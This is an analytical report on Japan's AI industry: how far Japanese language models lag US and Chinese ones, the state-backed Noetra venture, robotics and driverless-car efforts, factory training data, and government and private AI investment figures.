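The best evidence of how models trained from scratch in Japan compare with foreign ones comes from LLM-jp-4, the series before LLM-jp-4.1. In April 2026 its developers reported that it scored higher than GPT-4o on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. OpenAI had released GPT-4o 23 months earlier, in May 2024, and a model older than GPT-4o might have matched LLM-jp-4's score.

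| Model | Measure | Comparable leading model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | general index | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| GLM-5.2 (China) | general index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Namazu Small | web research | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11–12 months |
| Namazu Small | general index, estimated from Nemotron 3 Super | o3 | about 19 months |
| LLM-jp-4 | conversation | GPT-4o | at least 23 months |
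| Rakuten AI 3.0 | general index, estimated from DeepSeek V3 | Claude 3 Opus | about 24 months |
| Namazu Small | facts from memory | before Claude 3 Opus | more than 32 months |

The three estimates of the gap in general ability agree fairly well, at 19 to 24 months, but all are rough. Two depend on a foreign model related to the Japanese one. The third uses a test on which strong models were already scoring high years ago, so it separates them poorly. The Japanese developers also chose which test results to publish.

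Another problem with public tests is that their questions and answers circulate online and can end up in training data. *How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. If Japanese models show the same pattern, they are several months further behind than their public scores suggest.

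Model size also distorts the comparison. Most of the newest Japanese models have around 30 billion parameters, and their developers want them to be cheap. A small model that matches the much larger models of early 2025 is good engineering. Japan would look much better if its models were compared with others of the same size, but ranking directly behind the United States and China depends on how capable a country's best model is, whatever its size. SoftBank's 460-billion-parameter model might score higher on a general index than the small ones, though its design is older.

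A lag in months also doesn't show how much models improved in that time. Leading models improved faster in 2026 than in 2024, so a developer 20 months behind now is further behind in capability than one who was 20 months behind two years ago.

### Are Japanese models better in Japanese?

Japanese companies often market their models as especially good at Japanese. The best recent evidence for this claim comes from translation. According to *PFN 发布 PLaMo 3 Translate 31B 模型* (杨, 2026), Preferred Networks reports that PLaMo 3 Translate has a higher average score on four translation benchmarks than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. These were very recent American models, so Japan was not behind on this task. Preferred Networks ran the comparison itself, but it has published the model's weights, so others can repeat the comparison.

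PLaMo 3 Translate is also cheap. Input costs 14 yen, about 9 US cents, per 100,000 characters, roughly the length of a Japanese novel. Part of the saving comes from the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces, called tokens, that the model processes. A tokenizer designed mainly for English splits Japanese into many small tokens, and the model must do a full round of calculation for each one. SB Intuitions reports that Sarashina's tokenizer needs half as many tokens as an American model's for the same Japanese text. For two models of equal size, that would halve the cost of reading a document and double the length of document that fits in memory.

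Closed American models, however, have held the top places on two public leaderboards of general tests in Japanese. The Institute of Science Tokyo runs one, called Swallow, and the American company Weights & Biases runs the other, called Nejumi. Both use Japanese questions to test reasoning, mathematics, programming and general knowledge as well as language. GPT-5, for instance, led Swallow's Japanese tests soon after its release in August 2025.

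The comparisons that Japanese developers publish don't support the claim that a domestic model is better in Japanese than the best foreign one. When Rakuten presented Rakuten AI 3.0 in December 2025, it compared the model's Japanese with that of GPT-4o, which was then 19 months old. NTT compared tsuzumi 2 mainly with open models of similar size. Both comparisons are still useful to a customer with one server and a limited budget.

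Foreign models do well in Japanese even though their developers pay it little attention, partly because they are trained on so much text. Japanese makes up about 30% of the training data for PLaMo 3 Translate. At that share, a training set of 5 trillion tokens would include 1.5 trillion Japanese tokens. A set of 30 trillion tokens would include just as much Japanese at a 5% share, and six times as much text overall. Much of what a model learns in English, such as how to solve an equation or find a bug, carries over to Japanese.

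Adapting a foreign model combines the two advantages. In February 2026, the team behind the Swallow leaderboard released Japanese versions of open models from OpenAI and Alibaba that scored higher in Japanese than the originals. Sakana AI's results fit this too, since its additional training greatly improved long-document reading and web research but hardly improved knowledge from memory.

The claim is true for translation and running costs, and often for models of the same size. It is false for difficult general work, where better reasoning makes up for slightly worse Japanese. Japanese models may still be better at things the leaderboards test poorly, such as honorific language in business letters or the unwritten conventions of Japanese contracts, but a company would have to test that on its own documents.

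### Noetra's owners and funding

Noetra is the Japanese government's main attempt to close the gap. SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda set it up in April 2026. Each holds at least 10% of the shares, and the company planned to hire about 100 AI engineers, according to Particle.news' *Japan’s Tech Giants Launch ‘Physical AI’ Venture to Build Trillion-Parameter Models*. Its president, Hironobu Tamba, previously ran SB Intuitions. SiliconANGLE's *Japanese tech giants launch joint venture targeting physical AI* (2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that SoftBank and NEC would develop a trillion-parameter model, Honda would be the first to use it, in its self-driving vehicles, and Sony's part would involve robotics.

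The state money comes through NEDO, the industrial research agency that also supports Fujitsu's and IBM Japan's chips. NEDO began accepting proposals in late March for a programme worth 1 trillion yen over five years, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda form new Japan-made AI venture*. It selected Noetra together with AIST, the research institute that runs the ABCI cluster. On June 30 METI announced 387.3 billion yen. In *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, Chen (2026) describes this as the amount for fiscal 2026 and says later payments are tied to progress. If Noetra receives the full trillion, payments over the remaining four years will average about 153 billion yen a year, less than half the first year's amount.

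Noetra says 44 companies and organisations had invested by the formal launch on July 16. That total includes the four core members, which some reports count separately. Noetra names 42 of the investors, including the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, the chip equipment maker Tokyo Electron, Japan's three largest banks, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Rakuten, Preferred Networks and Sakana AI. NTT, one of the country's main model developers, and Toyota, its largest carmaker, are not on the list.

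Many of Noetra's researchers are on loan, and the company is built around engineers from its core members, other investors, AIST and Preferred Networks. It will also work with 13 research institutions, including the Institute of Science Tokyo, Oxford and Cambridge, on topics such as image generation and human-robot cooperation, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026). Its computing site will be in Sakai, near Osaka, according to the same article.

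### What Noetra plans to build

Noetra will start with a reasoning language model, which it aims to build in phases from fiscal 2026 (ending in March 2027). The model should understand Japanese well, follow instructions and be able to serve as the core of AI agents. By fiscal 2028 Noetra plans an "omni-modal" model that can process text, images, video and sound together. By fiscal 2030 it wants to build what it calls "Real-world Native AI", which should understand space and physical properties well enough to work in real environments. Companies will then adapt these models to particular robots and machines.

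The order makes technical sense. To carry out a spoken request, a robot has to understand the words, connect them with its camera images, and predict what will happen when it pushes or lifts something. Developers usually build the language ability first because text is plentiful, while recordings of physical work are scarce and expensive.

Noetra's schedule is slow, however, compared with what other developers have already released. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so a Noetra model released in March 2027 would come 30 months later. Google's Gemini models have accepted text, images, video and sound since 2024, four to five years before Noetra's deadline for the same combination. Noetra's models should be far better than those early ones, but other developers will have improved theirs too. The fiscal 2030 goal is the only one that remains largely unachieved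 worldwide.

### The case for Noetra

The best argument is that Japanese manufacturers have decades of records on how to weld, grind, assemble and inspect, and much of this data has never been on the internet. They are reluctant to give it to a foreign AI company that also serves their competitors. Junichi Miyakawa, SoftBank's chief executive, argues that Japan needs somewhere for companies to use such data securely within the country. If Noetra can persuade its investors to share enough of it, the company will have training material that American laboratories can't simply buy or download.

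A strong Noetra model could also help to train smaller ones. Many developers improve a small model by training it on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, but American companies forbid customers to train competing models this way. A country with its own strong general model could use it to train many small models for factories and offices, without relying on a model that someone else could withdraw.

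Japan has at least seven serious AI developers, but most train models of only around 30 billion parameters on modest budgets. Tamba, Noetra's CEO, wants to bring this scattered work together and offer the world a "third option" beside American and Chinese AI. In an interview reported in Okasaka's *Robot AI company Noetra is 'last chance' for Japan, CEO says*, he called the company a "last chance" for the country. He is raising public money, which gives him a reason to say so, but a model of the size Noetra plans is probably beyond the budget of any one of the small developers.

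Takayuki Morita, NEC's chief executive, sees Noetra's value partly in economic security, because it would give Japan more options. On that view, a Japanese model is worth having even if it isn't the best in the world, as long as the country could get by with it if a foreign supplier withdrew.

### The doubts

Sakana AI's David Ha calls foundation models one of the fastest-depreciating assets in history. A year after a model is built for hundreds of millions of dollars, an equally good one may be free to download. But Sakana AI is an investor in Noetra and is now starting its own pretraining, so Ha evidently thinks such models are worth building at the right price. His argument is strongest against a slow programme. If Noetra's reasoning model comes out 20 months behind the leaders, Japanese companies could choose a Chinese open-weight model that is only three months behind, unless they distrust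 its origin or need something only Noetra's data can provide.

The company also has to work until June 2028 without its own large computing site. In the meantime it will use machines run by Japanese providers. A rough calculation shows what those allow. Pretraining takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters from July 2025, used 32 billion of them at a time and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens:

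6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

SoftBank's cluster, equivalent to about 14,000 H100s, could do that in about six days at a fifth of its peak speed. Laboratories use much more computing on experiments, failed attempts and post-training than on the final training run. Even so, SoftBank has had enough machines since mid-2025 to train a model of that class. Japan probably lacked the experience, data and number of researchers to make such a run succeed, and perhaps a business reason to try.

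Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, one of the largest American models, also from July 2025. On the same assumptions, SoftBank's cluster would need nearly three years to perform that many. Noetra's planned site could do it in two months, but only from the middle of 2028, three years after Grok 4 came out. By then the same number of operations will produce a much better model, because training methods keep improving, and the leading laboratories will be using far more. The site would therefore let Noetra compete with good open-weight models but probably not with the most advanced models.

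Noetra's 44 investors may struggle to agree on what it should build. Honda wants better cars, the banks want something that reads documents, and several of the robot makers compete with one another. FANUC says it invested to support Noetra's vision and to better understand technical developments in physical AI, which falls well short of a promise to share factory data. Companies that invest a little money to watch the others will not give Noetra much data to train on.

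Noetra's investors are also still developing their own models. Since the July launch, Preferred Networks has released PLaMo 3 Translate, SoftBank has opened its Sarashina3 trial, and Sakana AI has released Namazu Small and announced Sawara. Some of this separate work is useful, because small specialised models meet needs that Noetra's will not. But good engineers are scarce, and the companies lending them to Noetra have their own deadlines. A company may also hesitate to lend its best people to a project that could make its own product obsolete.

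The annual reviews of its funding could also hurt Noetra. They protect taxpayers from funding a failure until 2031, but they also reward steady, visible progress. Noetra could show progress fastest with a Japanese chatbot that gets good benchmark scores, but its most valuable product would be a model that learns from factory data, which may show little for several years.

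## Robots, self-driving cars and factory data

The November draft singles out physical AI and automated driving partly because the government thinks Japan has fallen behind in language models. In the AI Robotics Strategy (AIロボティクス戦略), which a group of ministries adopted on March 26, 2026, and amended in May, officials concede that Japan was late to compete in AI that depended mostly on web text and computing power. They expect hardware, safety design and experience of running machines to matter more once AI has to move things in the real world.

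Japan also needs the machines because its workforce is shrinking. Its population fell every year from 2011 to 2024, and its working-age population may shrink by another 15 million over the next 20 years, according to figures the investor Hogil Doh gave Digital Today. Doh says firms buy physical AI to keep factories and warehouses running with fewer workers. Japan's robot and car makers could supply much of this equipment, and officials believe Japanese factories hold data that foreign laboratories lack.

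### How a robot learns a task

Most factory robots repeat a fixed sequence of movements exactly and don't learn. An engineer programs the sequence by moving the arm through it and saving each position. This works well for welding identical car bodies, but a small factory that changes products every week must keep paying for new programming.

To teach a robot a job such as taking metal brackets from a bin and placing them in a press, developers usually begin with teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the job. A computer records the camera images, the angle of each joint, the force at the gripper and the person's commands. At 50 records a second, an hour of work produces 180,000 records. Staff then remove bad attempts, align the sensors' clocks and label each step.

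These recordings train a robot foundation model. Many developers start with a model that has already learned from the web to connect pictures with words, then teach it to produce movements as well, which makes it a vision-language-action model. In the simplest method, training reduces

error = average of (model's command − person's command)²

over all the recorded moments. The web data teaches the model what a bracket looks like, and the recordings teach it how to pick one up.

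Recordings are expensive, so developers also train the model in simulation. In a July 2026 lecture, the Cabinet Office cited Nvidia's Cosmos, a platform for creating synthetic data, as an example. But simulated friction and lighting never quite match real conditions, so a robot that succeeds in simulation may still drop a part in the factory.

In the finished robot, the model outputs a short movement several times a second. A conventional controller, running perhaps a thousand times a second, converts each movement into motor currents, and a separate safety system can stop the arm regardless of the model's output. Japanese robot makers have decades of experience with controllers and safety systems, but much less with the models.

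Factory data is most useful after a robot's AI model has had its general training. Recordings from the plant can then adapt the model to the specific parts and machines used there, sometimes with only a few hours of material. Inspection records show which parts later turned out to be faulty, which the recorded movements don't show. Once the robot is working, the company can record its mistakes and train it again.

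### Strong in factory arms, weak in newer robots

In January 2026 METI presented figures from a NEDO report, which put Japanese companies' share of the industrial robot market at 65.9% by value in 2022. The strategy gives about 70% for 2024, mainly in robots for making cars and chips. Neither figure can be a share of all the robots sold today. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's world association, counted just over 600,000 installations in 2025 in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Chinese makers supplied 195,000 of them in China alone:

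195,000 ÷ 600,000 ≈ 32%

That leaves at most 68% for Japanese, European, Korean and American makers together. Japan's share of world production was nearer 40% in earlier IFR figures. Japan may still be the largest producer, but the government's 70% figure must reflect higher prices or a narrower definition.

Japanese factories installed 36,219 robots in 2025, down 19% from the year before, and the United States overtook Japan. Japan fell from second to third in installations, which is the position the November draft sets as a goal, directly behind China and the United States. The IFR expects slight growth and no major recovery soon. Japanese robot makers export most of their robots, so they depend on the home market less than one might assume from the drop in installations.

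| | Japan | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 36,219 | 354,000 | about 38,500 |
| Industrial robots in use, 2024 | about 450,000 | about 2 million | about 390,000 |
| Makers' share of industrial robot sales, 2022 | 65.9% | 15.1% | 0.5% |
| Makers' share of service robot sales, 2022 | 11.7% | 33.3% | 35.5% |
| Models among nine leading humanoids, 2026 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

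The number of robots China installed in 2025 was almost four fifths of Japan's entire stock. China still has fewer industrial robots relative to its manufacturing workforce, with 166 per 10,000 employees compared with Japan's 446, according to earlier IFR figures. Foreign makers' installations in China rose 27% in 2025, while those of Chinese makers rose 15%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

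Japan is also strong in components. Sony makes about half of the world's image sensors by value. Nabtesco and Harmonic Drive Systems are leading makers of speed reducers, the precise gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy arm slowly. Nabtesco puts its share at around 60% for the joints of medium and large industrial robots. A factory arm usually has six powered joints and a humanoid has several times as many, so the Japanese gear makers could sell far more parts if humanoids succeed. But Chinese gear makers charge less, and the robots' motors depend on Chinese rare earths.

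Japan is much weaker in service robots, which work outside factory production in places such as warehouses, shops and hospitals. The same NEDO report put the service robot market, including drones, at 2.8 trillion yen in 2022, three and a half times the size of the industrial robot market. The ministries admit in the strategy that Japanese makers responded too slowly to customers who wanted affordable machines that were easy to install.

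The gap is widest in humanoids. The nine leading models that the Cabinet Office compared in its lecture came from five American companies, three Chinese and one Norwegian. Industry estimates put worldwide shipments in 2025 at between 13,000 and 18,000. The Chinese firms AgiBot and Unitree shipped around 10,000 of those, while the best-known American makers shipped a few hundred in total and Japanese makers shipped almost none. Many of the Chinese machines went to laboratories, exhibitions and training centres, so shipments are a poor measure of how much useful work humanoids do.

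Google, Nvidia and the start-up Physical Intelligence have led US work on robot foundation models, and Chinese companies including AgiBot and Xiaomi have also published models. The AI Robot Association (AIRoA), a group of companies and researchers founded in December 2024, runs Japan's main open effort. It has funding from NEDO and plans to release a test version around June 2027. Physical Intelligence published the weights of its π0 model in February 2025, 28 months before that date, a gap slightly longer than Japan's estimated lag in language models.

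Japan's established robot makers have been more cautious. 北九州市ロボット・DX推進センター, a robot support centre in Kitakyushu, reports that they develop humanoids but put more effort into adding physical AI to factory robots. Fanuc has published software that lets outside AI systems control its arms, so it can sell them regardless of who builds the best model. This is good business and would help keep Japan indispensable, though factories could end up using American AI to control Japanese arms. The centre also found that few local robot installers know the open software involved.

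### Ten million robots by 2040

The strategy's main domestic target is to have about 10 million AI robots, excluding self-driving cars and drones, at work in Japan by 2040. The ministries also want Japan to have more than 30% of the world market in multi-purpose robots, which they expect to reach 60 trillion yen. In the strategy overview, they describe this as making Japan a "third pole" beside the United States and China.

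Today's closest equivalent is the stock of about 450,000 industrial robots, a figure from The Robot Report. If it is about the same at the end of 2026, reaching 10 million by the end of 2040 requires

(10,000,000 ÷ 450,000)^(1/14) ≈ 1.25

or growth of 25% a year for 14 years. The world's stock grew 9% in 2025. Even this flatters the starting point, because very few of the present robots are AI robots in the strategy's sense.

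The roadmap attached to the strategy sets targets of 160,000 robots in small-batch manufacturing by 2030 and 2.21 million by 2040. For logistics, the targets are 80,000 and 1.6 million. Together the two sectors would grow from 240,000 robots to 3.81 million, or 32% a year for ten years. If Japan's whole robot fleet grew at that rate, it would add about 2.4 million robots in 2040, four times as many as all the world's factories installed in 2025. Japan builds about 8 million cars a year, so production on that scale is possible, but it would take an industry more like carmaking than today's robot business.

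The first stage looks more achievable than the second. Until about 2030 the ministries plan mainly for robots that patrol, inspect, clean and carry things. Work that needs fingers, such as assembling small parts, comes later, and the roadmap describes today's AI robots as slow, imprecise and limited to simple jobs. Most of the 2040 total therefore depends on skills that developers have yet to make reliable. The ministries also calculated the targets assuming they would get all the policy resources they needed.

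The ministries acknowledge that Japan's earlier robot plans, from 2015 and 2019, led to trials but not to enough demand for mass production. High prices kept customers from ordering, and makers would not invest without orders. This time the government intends to buy robots early and steadily for disaster response, construction and defence. It is also reviewing safety rules, including one that generally requires fences or similar protection around industrial robots with motors above 80 watts.

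Funding and detailed rules were still under discussion in November. The government listed physical AI among 16 priorities for a growth plan due by the end of the year, according to 日本時事新聞's *成長戦略の実行計画案、重点16項目を提示 首相、日銀ETFの追加売却益を新特別会計の財源に* (2026). Six days later, 日本時事新聞 reported, robotics companies asked Takaichi for continuous support from development to mass production and for several years of help for customers. Their requests suggest that demand is still a problem.

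China's nearest target is to have 10,000 robots in commercial use by the end of 2026, across 100 kinds of work, according to Tom's Guide's *Japan plans to deploy 10 million robots by 2040*.

### Driverless cars

Japan legalised Level 4 driving, in which a vehicle needs no human driver under set conditions, in April 2023. The first service opened the next month in Eiheiji, a town in Fukui prefecture, where small carts follow a buried guide wire for about two kilometres at up to 12 kilometres an hour. By early 2026, roughly ten places had Level 4 services, mostly buses on short fixed routes. The government had aimed for about 50 by March 2026 and more than 100 a year or two later.

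These services are useful in towns that cannot find bus drivers, but Japan has nothing on the scale of the robotaxi fleets abroad. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, provides more than half a million rides a week in American cities. Baidu's Apollo Go was providing about 250,000 a week in late 2025, mostly in China, and its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide each had more than 1,000 robotaxis by early 2026.

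Software explains part of the difference. The older, modular approach uses separate programs to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path, with many rules that engineers write by hand. An end-to-end model is a single network that learns to turn camera images into steering and braking. It can handle situations nobody wrote a rule for, but its mistakes are harder to explain. The Liberal Democratic Party complained in its April white paper that Japan still depended on modular systems, and called for better ways to test the safety of end-to-end ones.

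Turing, a Tokyo start-up founded in 2021, is the best-known Japanese company devoted to end-to-end driving. Tier IV, which leads the development of the open-source driving software Autoware, is also working on it. The large carmakers are also turning to foreign companies. Nissan plans to use software from Britain's Wayve in cars from fiscal 2027. Honda, a founder of Noetra, also works with the American company Helm.ai. Toyota develops its own systems and has partnerships with Waymo and Nvidia.

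Foreign companies are also entering Japan directly. Waymo began collecting data on Tokyo's streets in April 2025 with the taxi company Nihon Kotsu and the taxi app GO, and Tesla started testing its driver-assistance software in Japan that summer. If either opens a large service before a Japanese developer does, it will take the lead in driving data, as the ruling party fears.

Japan's carmakers could help it catch up in driving data. They sell more than a quarter of the world's new cars, and Toyota alone sells over 10 million a year. With suitable cameras and computers, and their owners' consent, those cars could gather far more driving data than any robotaxi fleet. Tesla has built its self-driving system largely on data from its customers' cars, but Japanese carmakers started late on the software and data collection. A government council has begun to discuss reforming rules that hold back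 AI and automated driving. Its recommendations are expected around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*.

### Does Japan really have better data?

Japan's advantage in factory data is plausible but unproven. The same white paper that presents this data as something to build on says it is scattered across companies, with too little standardisation and sharing. According to the ministries' strategy, video, sound, force readings and maintenance records differ in format, detail and quality between machines and between stages of production, so developers often can't train on them as they are. Someone must first label the data, synchronise it, remove noise, and settle questions about who owns it and who appears in it.

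Much of the data that factories keep is also poorly suited to teaching robots how to move. A welding robot that repeats the same programmed motion a million times produces nearly identical records. These may help predict when a motor will fail, but they teach a model very little about handling an unfamiliar object. Recordings of an experienced polisher at work would be more valuable, but most workshops have never made any.

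For the same reason, China's larger fleet doesn't automatically give it more useful data. The IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) puts China's industrial robots at about 4.5 times Japan's, but most of those robots also repeat fixed programs. China leads because its companies and local governments record data deliberately, in dozens of training centres where workers steer robots through household and factory tasks all day.

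Published datasets show roughly how far Japan trails in robot training data. The first large release from Japan's AIRoA, in 2025, contained about 94 hours of recordings from a Toyota assistance robot. The open dataset from China's AgiBot contained nearly 3,000 hours, about 32 times as much, a far wider gap than that between the two countries' robot fleets. In November 2025 the American start-up Generalist AI said it had 270,000 hours and was adding 10,000 a week, enough to match AIRoA's release in about an hour and a half. Hours are a crude measure, since varied work teaches more than repetition and companies keep much of their data private. Still, Generalist had no national fleet of factory robots to draw on, which suggests that money and organisation matter more than the number of robots installed.

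The Japanese government has started to pay for the same kind of work. Through GENIAC, METI covers half of large companies' eligible costs for developing robot models and two thirds of smaller companies' costs. Eligible costs include the robots needed for the work. The policy package that accompanies the strategy extends this support to "data factories", which are sites set up to produce training data, and to cleaning up data from existing workplaces. In the July plan, the Cabinet Office told ministries to begin using field data without waiting for it to be fully structured. Parliament has also amended the privacy law so that companies can, under certain conditions, share personal data for AI development without each person's consent. That could make it easier to share video in which employees appear, though officials still have to write the detailed rules.

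Persuading companies to share is harder, so AIRoA requires anyone who uses its data or models to contribute a certain amount of data in return. METI's January slides listed Toyota, Nissan, Denso, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric among AIRoA's members, but not Fanuc or Yaskawa, Japan's two best-known robot makers. Both have invested in Noetra, which may compete with AIRoA for the same recordings.

A company with an unusually good polishing process has little reason to contribute data about it to a model that its competitors can download. It might agree to train a private copy on its own premises, and the strategy allows for closed networks to keep such data from leaking. The factory would then get a better robot, but its data would not improve the shared Japanese model.

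## Public and private investment

Rapidus, Noetra and the planned data factories all depend on public money. Published figures for Japan's investment in AI range from about 0.5 trillion to 370 trillion yen. The small figures are government budgets, and the large ones are mostly investments the government hopes companies will make by 2040. Dollar equivalents use 161 yen to the dollar, the rate implied by Chen's report on Noetra's subsidy, so 1 trillion yen is about $6.2 billion.

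### The budget for fiscal 2026

Japan's fiscal year starts in April. Ministries send their requests to the Finance Ministry by the end of August, the Cabinet adopts a draft in December, and parliament usually passes it by the end of March. Parliament has also tended to pass a supplementary budget late in the year, and ministries spend much of that money in the following fiscal year. AI programmes have relied heavily on supplementary budgets, so the initial budget alone can understate their funding.

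Officials publish two main totals, which overlap. One is METI's combined spending on AI and chips, which is 1,239 billion yen ($7.7 billion) for fiscal 2026, up from 332.8 billion the year before, according to its budget summary. Three items appear to make up nearly all of it: 673.8 billion yen for a research programme whose largest beneficiary is Rapidus, 150 billion for shares in a maker of next-generation chips, and 387.3 billion for Japan's main foundation model, which Noetra is to build. Part of the money comes from a climate programme's bonds, which the government will repay with future charges on carbon emissions. METI lists Noetra's grant among the projects funded this way.

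The other total covers AI in all ministries but leaves out most of the money for chips. The Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について* puts it at 502.7 billion yen for fiscal 2026, up from 196.9 billion in fiscal 2025. Noetra's 387.3 billion yen makes up 77% of the 2026 total, and the remaining 115.4 billion yen is 41% less than the whole AI budget for fiscal 2025.

With supplementary budgets included, public funding for AI is growing even without Noetra, though much more slowly than the total. AI measures received 438 billion yen in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget, up from 165.3 billion a year earlier, according to a Cabinet Office summary. If each supplementary budget is added to the initial budget that followed it, AI funding rose from 362 billion yen to 941 billion. Without Noetra, it rose by 53%, to 553 billion.

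These figures are budgets rather than spending, and both Cabinet Office totals include payments into funds that can hold money for several years before a company receives it. Little of the total goes directly to defence, although the security documents now cover AI. The Cabinet Office lists about 6.8 billion yen for research on unmanned combat vehicles and 3.8 billion yen for research on using AI to make decisions faster.

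According to the same METI summary, the government is giving its export insurer 1.78 trillion yen in special bonds, nearly one and a half times what METI budgeted for AI and chips at home. The bonds back Japan's promise of $550 billion of investment in the United States, which is part of the two countries' tariff agreement. The insurer can cash them only if it faces very large claims, so they are a guarantee and may cost nothing.

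### The requests for fiscal 2027

On August 31, 2026, METI requested 7.8 trillion yen for fiscal 2027, including 2 trillion for AI, semiconductors and robots, according to The Star's *Ministry seeks unprecedented US$49bil budget* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The ministry also asked for 680 billion yen to secure critical minerals such as rare earths.

The increase is smaller than it looks, because Takaichi wants to stop relying on supplementary budgets. Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget* says METI included costs that it would usually leave for a supplementary budget. The 2 trillion yen should therefore be compared with the fiscal 2026 budget plus the supplementary budget before it, which the Finance Ministry puts at about 1.5 trillion yen for AI and chips. On this basis the request is up by about a third, and some of the rise may come from adding robots to the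 category.

Reports also differ on METI's total. Xinhua's *Japan's FY2027 budget requests hit record 915 bln USD* (2026) gives 5.70 trillion yen, using Finance Ministry figures. These probably cover only the government's general account, while METI also counts its special accounts for energy and patents. Newsweek Japan reports that METI asked for another 150 billion yen, outside the ordinary budget, to buy shares in the chipmaker Rapidus through the state's investment and loan programme.

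The final budget could be higher or lower. For fiscal 2026, ministries requested 188.9 billion yen for AI, plus some items without amounts, and the final figure was more than two and a half times that amount. Excluding Noetra's grant, ministries received less than they had requested.

This year the Finance Ministry has more reason to cut. Requests from all ministries reached a record 143 trillion yen, including 12 trillion under a new investment category with no ceiling. Xinhua puts debt costs alone at 36.6 trillion yen, 18 times METI's request for AI, chips and robots. The Cabinet will settle the draft budget by the end of December, around the time it plans to adopt the security documents. The budget will be the first real sign of how much the Cabinet is willing to spend on the new aim.

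### The 370 trillion yen plan

In June 2026 Takaichi presented a plan for about 370 trillion yen of public and private investment through fiscal 2040 (The Business Times, *Japan’s PM Takaichi unveils 370 trillion yen long-term spending plan*, 2026). The government approved it in July and relaxed its fiscal rules to help pay for it (Li, *Japan loosens fiscal reins for JPY370 trillion AI, semiconductor strategy*, 2026). The plan covers 17 sectors, including AI, chips and space.

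Yu (2026), in *Japan puts JPY101.6 trillion AI chip push*, gives the share for AI and chips as 101.6 trillion yen, or 27% of the whole. A footnote in the Second AI Basic Plan divides this sum into 23.1, 10.5 and 68.0 trillion yen, but the English translation garbles it. There, all three figures seem to describe investment in semiconductors, "which form the core of vertical AI, physical AI" and other systems. The Japanese draft is clear:

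- vertical AI: 23.1 trillion yen
- physical AI, especially AI robots: 10.5 trillion yen
- semiconductors at the core of "physical intelligent systems": 68.0 trillion yen

Two thirds of the money labelled "AI" is for chips. The allocation for physical AI, which the November draft singles out, is the smallest of the three, at 750 billion yen a year over 14 years. The Cabinet Office's word for these amounts, 想定 (*sōtei*), means "assumed" or "envisaged", which is weaker than the English "projected".

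| Money | Trillion yen | Status |
|---|---|---|
| METI, AI and chips, fiscal 2025 | 0.33 | budgeted |
| METI, AI and chips, fiscal 2026 | 1.24 | budgeted |
| AI and chips, fiscal 2026 plus previous supplementary budget | about 1.5 | budgeted |
| METI, AI, chips and robots, fiscal 2027 | 2.0 | requested |
| AI and chips, public and private, to fiscal 2040 | 101.6 | hoped for |
| The same, average per year | 7.3 | hoped for |

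How much of the 101.6 trillion yen would come from the state? An earlier framework gives a rough idea. In 2024 the government promised more than 10 trillion yen of support for AI and chips by fiscal 2030 and hoped this would lead to 50 trillion yen of public and private investment over ten years. If the state again supplied a fifth, it would pay

101.6 × 0.2 ÷ 14 ≈ 1.45 trillion yen a year

which is about what it already budgets. Companies would have to supply the other 5.8 trillion yen a year. The plan therefore depends much more on persuading companies than on raising public spending.

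Companies in Japan have been hard to persuade to invest more at home. In its July lecture, the Cabinet Office noted that their domestic investment had stayed between 80 and 90 trillion yen a year for 30 years. Investment under the whole plan would average 26 trillion yen a year, nearly a third of that amount. Some of this must be investment that companies would have made anyway, such as new equipment in existing chip factories, and counting it would make the target easier to reach without increasing total investment. The Cabinet Office also forecast in the lecture that AI-related investment, such as data centres, would triple from 0.4 trillion yen in 2024 to 1.2 trillion in 2029. Under the plan, investment in vertical and physical AI alone would average 2.4 trillion yen a year, though the definitions differ.

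In 2022 the government set a similar target of raising yearly investment in start-ups to 10 trillion yen by fiscal 2027. In 2024 start-ups in all fields raised less than 0.8 trillion yen.

The new plan addresses one weakness, the habit of funding long projects a year at a time. Japan Herald's *Japan plans major AI, chip and space investment push* cites a Nikkei report that the government was considering multi-year budgets and "bridging bonds", issued with a specific repayment plan. A company deciding whether to build a factory cares a lot about whether its subsidy will still exist in its third year. A working group under the Cabinet Office and METI began discussing the investment roadmap for AI and chips only in February.

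### Private investment in AI companies

Stanford's 2026 AI Index counted $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion in Chinese ones. For 2024, the figures were $109.1 billion for the United States, $9.3 billion for China and about $0.9 billion for Japan. Even if Japan's total had tripled in 2025, it would have been about 1% of the American total.

The Cabinet Office admitted in the July plan that Japan's gap in private investment had widened by 2025, and Stanford's data support this. American companies received about 100 times as much as Japanese ones in 2023 and nearly 120 times in 2024. Japan's investment grew slightly faster than China's, but from such a low base that the gap in dollars still increased. The Cabinet Office also says that investment is rising sharply in some countries with smaller economies than Japan's. In Sweden, for example,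 it rose from $1.9 billion to $4.3 billion in one year.

Japan has a fair number of AI start-ups, but few large ones. Stanford counted nearly 400 newly funded AI companies in Japan between 2013 and 2024, about as many as in Germany. They raised around $6 billion in total, an average of $15 million each, compared with around $70 million in the United States and China. Sakana AI, one of Japan's most valuable start-ups, raised about $135 million in November 2025, less than a thousandth of US AI investment that year.

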